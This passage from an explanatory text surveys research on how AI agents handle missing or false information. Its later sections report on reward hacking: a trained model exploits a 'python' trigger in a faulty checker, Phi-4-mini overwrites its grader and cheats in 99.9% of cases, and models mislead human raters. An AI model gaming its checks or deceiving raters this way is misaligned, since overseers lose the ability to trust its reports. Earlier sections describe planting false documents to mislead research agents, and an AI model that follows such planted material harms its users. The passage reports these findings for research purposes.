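When an AI agent lacks a fact, it has to notice that the fact is missing and work out who or what could supply it. If a false document supplies an answer, nothing seems to be missing, and the agent has to check an answer it already has.

### Ask the user or check the records?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a later flight. Only the customer knows whether "later" means this evening or tomorrow, but the ticket number and the available seats are in the airline's database. The agent would waste the customer's time by asking for the ticket number, but it might book the wrong flight if it didn't ask what "later" means. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROUR, a program that decides at each step whether an agent should ask the user, check the records or act.

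The first analysis covered 19,022 uncertain steps in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of the steps, the information the agent needed was available in its environment, for example in a database or a company policy. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up. These percentages come from tasks with well-stocked databases, and an agent planning a wedding would probably depend more on its user.

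PROUR has a language model make five separate guesses at what the user wants. For each guess k, it estimates the probability pₖ(a) of every plausible next action a. It measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities by its entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. If p̄ is the average of the five sets of probabilities, the total uncertainty H(p̄) splits into two parts:

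doubt about the world = average of H(pₖ)

doubt about the user's goal = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

Suppose an agent considers two equally likely meanings of a customer's "later", "this evening" and "tomorrow". If each meaning would make the agent certain about which flight search to run, but the searches differ, then averaging the two gives a 50–50 choice. That is one bit of uncertainty, all of it about the goal. If both meanings instead lead to the same 50–50 choice between two booking records, the uncertainty is all about the world, and asking the customer what "later" means would not reduce it.

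If doubt about the goal is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. If not, but doubt about the world is above 0.20, it checks the records. Otherwise, it acts. The goal comes first because the right check may depend on it. Li and colleagues chose the limits using 240 labelled steps, and a different model needs different limits.

A small model then writes the question. In training, its reward is how much the reply raises the probability it gives to the right target. The target is the user's true goal when the agent asks the user, and the next action in a reference solution when the agent checks the records.

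| Method | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR without asking the user | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR without checking the records | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR with a model choosing directly, without the formulas | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

PROUR's average success rate was 28.17%, 4.57 points above the best earlier method. The formulas account for about half of that lead, since a model that simply chose between asking, checking and acting came within 2.4 points of the full system, a difference of about five of the 165 test tasks. The formulas also take a lot of computation, at about 30 model calls per decision. But the approach helped a stronger agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raising its success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

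### Asking for the facts that change the plan

Users often know many things that an agent doesn't, but only some of them affect the decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Ask2Decide to see whether agents ask about the things that do. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an operator knows what is different today, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

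An optimisation program calculates how much each hidden fact matters, using the minimax regret described earlier. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best, up to 1. The regret of not knowing fact h is the loss that even the safest plan x might incur:

regret(h) = min over x of max { loss of x without h, loss of x with h }

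If a new rule only removes options and lengthens the shortest route from 100 to 120 kilometres, the regret is 0.20. If the same plan is best with or without the rule, the regret is zero.

A missing fact can lower the best possible profit and still have zero regret if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't help. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

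Many of the facts that affect the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that doesn't affect it. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

| Model | Loss of first plan, having to ask | Loss when told everything | Learned facts that matter | Learned twins |
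|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could solve most of the problems when given all the facts, but they didn't find out enough by asking. When they had to ask, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task. GPT-6.1 Sol asked far more, but on the 17 largest tasks with proven best plans, it asked an average of 11.2 questions and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

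No agent could avoid the twins completely, because it couldn't know in advance whether vehicle 2 had to be back at 10:40 or 9:00. But the agents could have used their own optimisation program to find out which changes would upset their plan, and asked about those first.

After an operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. This reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62, and even GLM-5.3 Flash improved a lot. Revising a plan is less useful when the first version has already sent the drivers out. Its usefulness also depends on how the operator responds. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore made the simulated operator behave more like the people before testing the four models.

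### Testing assumptions by experiment

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask but can run an experiment. Fang and Ke (2025) tested this in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* with a simulated robot arm that always lands a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. This is a systematic error, like the thermometer's, so an agent can measure the offset by comparing a few commands with the resulting positions, then subtract it.

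The InfoSeeker method prompts a language model to test its assumptions and summarise what it has learned before making each plan. The table compares InfoSeeker with the best of four other planning methods on tasks with a hidden fault or an unknown starting condition.

| Problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
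| Arm misses by a fixed distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Unknown block in storage, one stack | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Unknown block in storage, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The largest gain Fang and Ke report is 74 points, for the arm with Gemini. InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative on the task with several stacks. Its tests count towards a limit of 100 actions, which may leave too few for a long task.

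Even when the other methods received InfoSeeker's description of what might be uncertain in the single-stack task, the best of them succeeded only 28% of the time, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. The tasks were small. The models are also old now, and newer ones may run such experiments without a special prompt.

### One false summary

In all of these tests, an agent that looked in the right place generally found the truth. *DRNoise* (2026) examines what happens when a search also turns up a false answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer directly, but the agent can work out that it is Brindle Components, either by combining a directory of supplier codes with certificate dates and delivery times or by following a separate chain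 of payment and gate records.

Each agent answered every question under two conditions. In the first, the searchable collection contained the true records and many background documents. In the second, it also contained one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer. In the supplier task, that document was a short trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
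|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points in the four strong models. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, but its accuracy was already low. The effect also appeared in a differently built agent, the research program MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

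GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches per task when the false document was present, compared with 7.1 when it was absent. It found every record in at least one chain on only 16 tasks, down from 45. It still retrieved at least one true record on all 100 tasks, so it usually had some evidence to compare with the false answer.

The researchers then changed the conditions for GPT-5.4 to see what would help. In the single run used for these tests, its accuracy with the false document was 12%, slightly below the three-run average in the table above.

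| Change | Correct with the false document present |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28% |
| Instruction to check summaries against the underlying records | 67% |
| Requirement to cite at least two separate records | 64% |
| A true report stating the answer replaces one chain of records | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 receives all the records directly | 91% |

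When GPT-5.4 was given all the records and no false document, it answered every question correctly. Adding the false document caused only nine errors. In the search test, the false document had replaced a correct answer on 68 tasks, so GPT-5.4 must have answered at least 59 of those correctly when it had all the records. It could usually resolve the conflict between the false document and the records, but when it had to search for the records itself, it often stopped before finding the evidence it needed.

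The specific instructions worked so well partly because they described the trap. They told GPT-5.4 to distrust summaries and follow the records, which was always right in this test. If someone had falsified the records and the summary were correct, the same instructions would lead the agent to the wrong answer.

The apparent source mattered less than the instructions. When the false answer came from a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to it on 84% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 83% when it came from an official audit. An anonymous forum post that hedged its claim still changed 54% of these answers.

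### Obtaining a refutation and using it

An agent may give a false answer because it never found the evidence against it, or because it found that evidence and didn't use it. *DRNoise* separates these failures with a formula:

P(false answer) = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here r is the probability that the agent obtains a refutation before it stops searching, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the probabilities that it gives the false answer without a refutation and with one. Suppose an agent obtains a refutation 40% of the time, and gives the false answer in 90% of cases without one and 30% with one. It will give the false answer 66% of the time overall. If it never gave the false answer after obtaining a refutation, this would fall only to 54%, while obtaining one 90% of the time would cut it to 36%.

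Refuting a wrong answer often takes less evidence than establishing the right one. For example, one late delivery rules out Orison Fabrication. To establish that Brindle Components is the right answer, the agent needs Brindle's certificate and all three of its delivery times, and it has to rule out every other supplier.

Even a very capable agent can give a false answer if it stops searching too early. Suppose a refutation takes five successful searches, and before each one there is a 20% chance that the agent accepts the false answer and stops. The agent will complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so it will give the false answer in the other 67% of cases, even if it always uses a refutation once it has one. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops by choice. In value-of-information terms, another search has no value to an agent that treats the false summary as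 certain.

The researchers traced three of GPT-5.4's failures in detail:

- In a question about a code name, it stopped after two searches, before it had found anything that could rule out the false answer. Without the false document it had made four searches and answered correctly.
- In a question about branches with working batteries, it retrieved a record listing the false branch's battery as under maintenance, but named that branch anyway.
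- In a question about suppliers, it retrieved everything it needed, including a record that the false supplier's 11:30 delivery had arrived at 12:06. This record appeared again two searches later, and GPT-5.4 still chose that supplier.

The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is. Broader counts suggest that failing to obtain the evidence was a larger problem than ignoring it. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 68 tasks, and it had retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of them. But part of a chain can be enough to refute the false answer, so GPT-5.4 may have had a refutation and ignored it on more than 10 tasks.

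### False papers in research reports

A research agent that writes a long report has more chances both to notice a false claim and to repeat it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with MisKnow-Agent, a system that generated a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. It then wrote documents supporting that conclusion, styled as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts from institutions of varying standing. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. Reports counted as adopting the false conclusion only if they endorsed it.

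None of the reports did so without false documents, but an average of 54.7% did with them. The table shows how this share varied across conditions. Most tests that didn't vary the number of documents used three papers from prestigious institutions.

| Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Number of documents: one, three, five | 54.7%, 61.0%, 58.3% |
| Timing: before research, during it, just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% |
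| Institution's standing: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% |
| Style: paper, blog, news article, post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% |
| Place in search results: top, spread out, bottom | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% |

Timing had the largest effect. Evidence the agent finds later may displace a false claim that arrives early, but the agent does no more research after one that arrives just before writing. WebThinker adopted early false claims 27.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. WebThinker repeatedly condenses its evidence, which may have removed some false claims. Its advantage disappeared when the claims arrived just before writing, which suggests that it was no better than DeerFlow at rejecting them.

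Moving a false document down the search results barely reduced its influence. Adding more false documents after the first also had little effect, but Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. When the false material was attributed to a low-standing institution, Gemini's rate fell to 8%. Because the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web search, they supplied the documents as local files, which a system might reasonably trust more than pages it found online.

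The three models that ran the research programs could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search, including these three, all classified it as misleading. But the three models often failed to use this ability while writing a report. Tests that supply documents directly showed a similar gap between judging a source and acting on the judgement.

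The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat everything as unverified until a primary or independent source confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

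The combination worked best for two of the models, but for the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it was worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. A checker with a separate collection would avoid this problem unless the false claim had spread there too.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

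Tests with planted documents measure how an agent reacts to false evidence, but not how often it will encounter any. If one search in 50 returned such a document and the agent adopted its claim 55% of the time, about 1.1% of answers would be wrong for this reason. A report that depended on 20 separate searches would contain at least one such error about 20% of the time.

Trusting a summary can also be reasonable. If ready-made summaries were right 95% of the time, an agent that copied them would do better on questions like those in *DRNoise* than GPT-5.4 did by working from records, and would need fewer searches. The planted summary was always wrong, so the test measured the harm from misplaced trust but not the time that trust can save or the errors it can prevent. Checking is most worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when someone has a motive to plant a false answer.

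In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, without planting anything for the models to find. They then compared the answers with the pages cited. Of the 761,495 citations they could assess, 30.6% did not faithfully reflect the page, mostly because the page did not support the claim at all. Separately, 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

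No model did well on both measures. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. Because answers usually contain several citations, a much higher share of answers had at least one failure, from 71.3% to 96.1% depending on the model.

The search systems probably explain much of this pattern. Models from the same company tended to cite similar kinds of source, and differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the sources were. Reasoning had more effect on how a model used its sources than on which sources it chose. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model, but the share of unsuitable sources changed by less than two percentage points.

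These percentages are not error rates for the answers. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs. A doctor's blog may be accurate even though the rating table counts blogs as unsuitable for medicine. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages, and they expect the true failure rates to be higher because many of the pages they couldn't retrieve were forums. An older model, GPT-4o mini, did the grading, though it agreed well with people on a sample.

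Newer models differ widely in what they do when information is missing. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks. Qwen's and Google's models often filled gaps without asking the user or stating their assumptions. A user without a car might therefore book a hotel before discovering that the travel plan requires driving. GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, usually stated their assumptions. Claude Opus 5 and the Qwen models searched the web more often than the GPT models did.

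These habits do not show how accurate a model is, since one that searches often may still accept the first answer it finds. The models' descriptions of their own habits were also unreliable, matching their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 characteristics. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will ask, search or guess therefore needs to watch it work.

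## What if the doubtful data describe the system's own goal?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward, which scores the results. Over time it learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. The reward is the agent's main information about its goal, and like other data, it comes from a source that can fail, such as a sensor, a scoring program or a human rater.

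Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor show the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. These errors are systematic, like the thermometer's offset, but more dangerous, because an agent that maximises reward will seek out situations where the error is largest.

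### True and observed reward

The formal model divides the world into a finite number of states, such as being in the shower or in the kitchen. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is what the agent receives:

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

The function Cₛ describes the corruption in state s. In a sound state it leaves the reward unchanged, and in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. Regret here is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

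If the corruption can take any form, no agent can cut the worst possible regret by more than half. The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 in the kitchen. These may be the true rewards, but in the mirror-image world the true rewards are 0 and 0.7, and the corruption subtracts each from 1. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in each. If it always stays in the shower, its regret is 0 in the first world and 0.7 in the second. Always staying in the kitchen swaps these figures. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 0.35 in each world, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

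### Why reasoning about true reward can fail

A more careful agent could treat the observed reward as evidence and maximise the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues proved that this agent can still fail almost completely, even if only two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there.

Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one its prior beliefs make most promising, say the state showing 1. But the same observations would occur if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the true reward of the state showing 0.1 were 1. The agent's regret would then be 0.9 at every step after it settles, or 1 − 1/n with n such states. A different prior might lead the agent to another state, but a similar swap would make that a poor choice too.

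The agent fails in the worst case because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it learns elsewhere can contradict an inflated reward reading. If its prior beliefs about corruption are accurate, it does as well as possible on average. But engineers who knew enough about the shower to supply those beliefs could probably have repaired the sensor instead.

### Checking one state from another

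The robot could instead ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. The short circuit distorts whatever the robot receives in the shower, but not what it hears elsewhere about the shower.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then that of state 2. A question mark means the agent can't see that reward.

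| Agent | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Cross-checking | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would require both states to be corrupt, so it can't be sure that state 2 is better than state 1. The cross-checking agent observes the same pair of rewards from both states. Any other pair would require both states to be corrupt, so this agent can determine the true rewards.

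If the two views had differed, the agent would have had the same problem as a program with two disagreeing sensors, so the general theorem has a stricter condition. An agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a trusted state or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. If q = 2 and there is no trusted state, the agent needs five observation points, just as a program needs five sensors to outvote two faulty ones. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per step falls towards zero.

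In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has seen everything, so the time it guarantees can be enormous. For ten states, four actions and five steps between the states furthest apart, the formula gives about 21 billion steps. A practical agent would have to explore more efficiently.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories about human values, or careful evaluations by a supervisor, could provide enough cross-checks. Watching a person act is less reliable, because each action gives information only about the states the person could soon reach.

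### Where the assumptions come from

Someone has to certify the trusted states. The suggested example is a laboratory where engineers have made almost certain that the reward is sound, but even with working equipment, the reward can be wrong if the people giving it are mistaken. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recalls an experiment in which evaluators watching videos of a robot hand sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. The paper proposes modelling what evaluators believe they are seeing, though nobody can specify those beliefs exactly.

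The agent can't discover q from its observations either, because a world with no corrupt states looks the same as one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. Engineers have to estimate q from tests or knowledge of the equipment, and a single software bug could corrupt every state at once.

A different assumption can make q unnecessary. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true rewards change gradually from place to place, while corrupt ones stand out. In one of their grids, true rewards on neighbouring squares differ by at most 1, so a square showing 11 beside one showing 7 is suspicious. A standard learning program that used the rewards as shown collected 48 units of true reward. With the suspicious rewards replaced by cautious estimates, it collected 64, the same as a program given the true rewards,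 although it needed about 1.8 times as many practice runs. The method would treat a real high reward in an otherwise ordinary area as suspicious, and it could miss an error that grows gradually from square to square.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can reduce the danger by not always seeking the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, which Jessica Taylor proposed, picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the shower is one of 40 such states, the robot has a 1 in 40 chance of ending up there, whereas a maximiser would always choose it.

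Everitt and colleagues derive a guarantee for worlds with plentiful good states, where at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. If a share c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the average regret is at most:

1 − (1 − √c)²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968. At least about 32 states pass it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%. Each of the other passing states is worth at least 0.968, which gives an expected true reward of about 0.94 and a regret of 0.06.

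The guarantee weakens quickly if c is wrong. If ten states are corrupt instead of one, all ten might be among the 32, and the regret could reach about a third. A designer who had known about all ten would have set the threshold at 0.9 and kept the regret below 0.19.

In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, one corrupt square showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Goal squares were worth 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, with Q-learning, a standard method, for comparison.

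| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | Quantilising, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Quantilising worked well only when good squares outnumbered the corrupt one. The results also varied widely between runs, because the agent commits to whichever square it happens to pick.

Language models offer a similar choice. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, selecting harder inevitably raises the true quality at first and then lowers it, and proposes a way to find how hard to select. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers, since a reward model may be accurate only on typical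 ones. But the right amount of restraint is hard to set if the people in charge can't detect when an agent is exploiting its reward, as *MONA* (2025) points out.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason for restraint. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal will do far worse than one acting at random, while an agent with the right intermediate level of capability will do well. The main condition is that pursuing an arbitrary goal with full competence would be disastrous, and anyone who doubts this has no reason to accept the conclusion.

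### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes an engineer writes the reward as a formula and forgets to include something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer, Alice, rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so the formula contains no penalty for lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the formula literally, it may drive straight through.

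Their method treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her own standards, in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour there)

A larger β means a more skilful designer. On maps without lava, a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from Alice's formula.

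The robot must then act on that uncertainty. Suppose crossing lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely, and the shortcut saves time worth 3. Crossing gains 3 on average but loses 7 in the worst case, so a robot that maximises the average will cross, while one that uses the worst-case rule will go round. In simulations, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. It did worse when its vision program could recognise only grass, dirt and targets, and so had to label lava as one of them.

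The agent with ten states failed, but this approach can succeed because the robot also has information about which environments Alice designed the reward for. Those environments play much the same role as trusted states. However, unless it can ask Alice, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They also assume that her mistakes are not systematic. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer writes separately for several environments and treats each as independent evidence, but this would not remove a misconception that affects all of them.

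### Raters who miss a swapped answer

Many language models learn from human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers often can't say how reliable the ratings are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major papers on the method don't report how often raters agreed.

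*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in four widely used datasets at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. At 50%, labels would be no better than coin tosses. Some of the labels counted as wrong may reflect real differences in taste.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, they were asked to explain the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Because the swaps came after the choice, the 91% doesn't measure how often labels are wrong in ordinary rating work. The result suggests that asking raters for their reasons is a weak check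 on their labels.

Language models used in place of people had different problems. Nine of 15 models almost never accepted a false statement about which answer they had chosen. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning to reject it. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Under explicit pressure to change their answers, models typically gave up their original choice about 91% of the time.

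Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping some of its labels at random. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which developers could easily overlook. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped, or 33% for a larger model. With half the labels flipped, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random, as expected when labels carry no information. Yet the model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

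The effect also depended on which pairs were flipped. Flipping the 30% that were hardest to judge nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the easiest 30% left it mostly intact. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, so tests with random flips may understate the damage.

Developers can estimate each rater's accuracy from their agreement with other raters and give more accurate raters more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this during training and reports better results on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method works best when the data show who gave each label, but the HelpSteer2 collection doesn't record this. Using several reward models also helps, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that exploitation persists when the models share errors.

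### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace raters with an automatic checker that rewards correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added faults to such a checker and used it to train small models on arithmetic. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

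| Fault in the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random faults did little harm because no behaviour could reliably trigger them. With the "Certainly" fault, the model learned to begin with that word and then do mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer earned full marks, better arithmetic no longer raised its score. With the "python" fault, it learned to write computer code that it couldn't run and make up the output.

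The checker's initial error rate didn't reliably predict these outcomes, since training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it on every tenth step overcame most of the harm from the "Certainly" fault. The "python" fault required it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept using a trigger word. Everitt and colleagues proved that one trusted view of each state is enough, but the agent in their theorem remembers what it learned from that view and disregards rewards that contradict it. Ordinary training instead adjusts the model to each new reward, even one that contradicts an earlier trusted reward.

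*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found across 58 studies that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. Errors harmed other models more, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

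Everitt and colleagues assumed that the corruption stays fixed and left open what happens if the agent can change it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and solving only 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled taking a shortcut, cheating fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

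People can be influenced too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* notes that models trained on human feedback have misled raters with limited time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs. An agent that can mislead raters can increase the number of corrupt observers, so no fixed value of q is safe. A majority vote then protects the reward only if most voters are beyond the agent's influence.

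## Who must check the data before a decision takes effect?

When an organisation acts on a record, the staff who keep the record, the official who approves the decision, and often the person it affects could each catch an error. If none of them has a clear duty to check, each may assume someone else has done so. An Australian welfare agency and the US military both acted on data they could have checked first.

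### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the Tax Office supplied annual figures. If these didn't match the income a person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the program spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

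Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13. They correctly report earning nothing while on the benefit, and owe nothing. But the program averages their annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been A$150, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total.

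The table compares this person with two others who had the same annual income and the same 13 fortnights on the benefit, but did not report their earnings for those fortnights.

| When the person earned the A$26,000 | True overpayment | Debt calculated by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Only before claiming | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Evenly through the year | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Only while on the benefit | A$7,800 | A$5,850 |

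The calculated debt is the same regardless of when the money came in, because an annual total doesn't include dates. A mismatch was a good reason to ask questions, because some recipients had been overpaid, but it couldn't show whether a particular person owed anything.

Employers often had better data in their payroll records, which the department had legal powers to demand. Instead, it left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from more than five years earlier. It also treated a missing reply as a reason to go ahead. A missing reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't, and someone who had moved house might never have received the letter.

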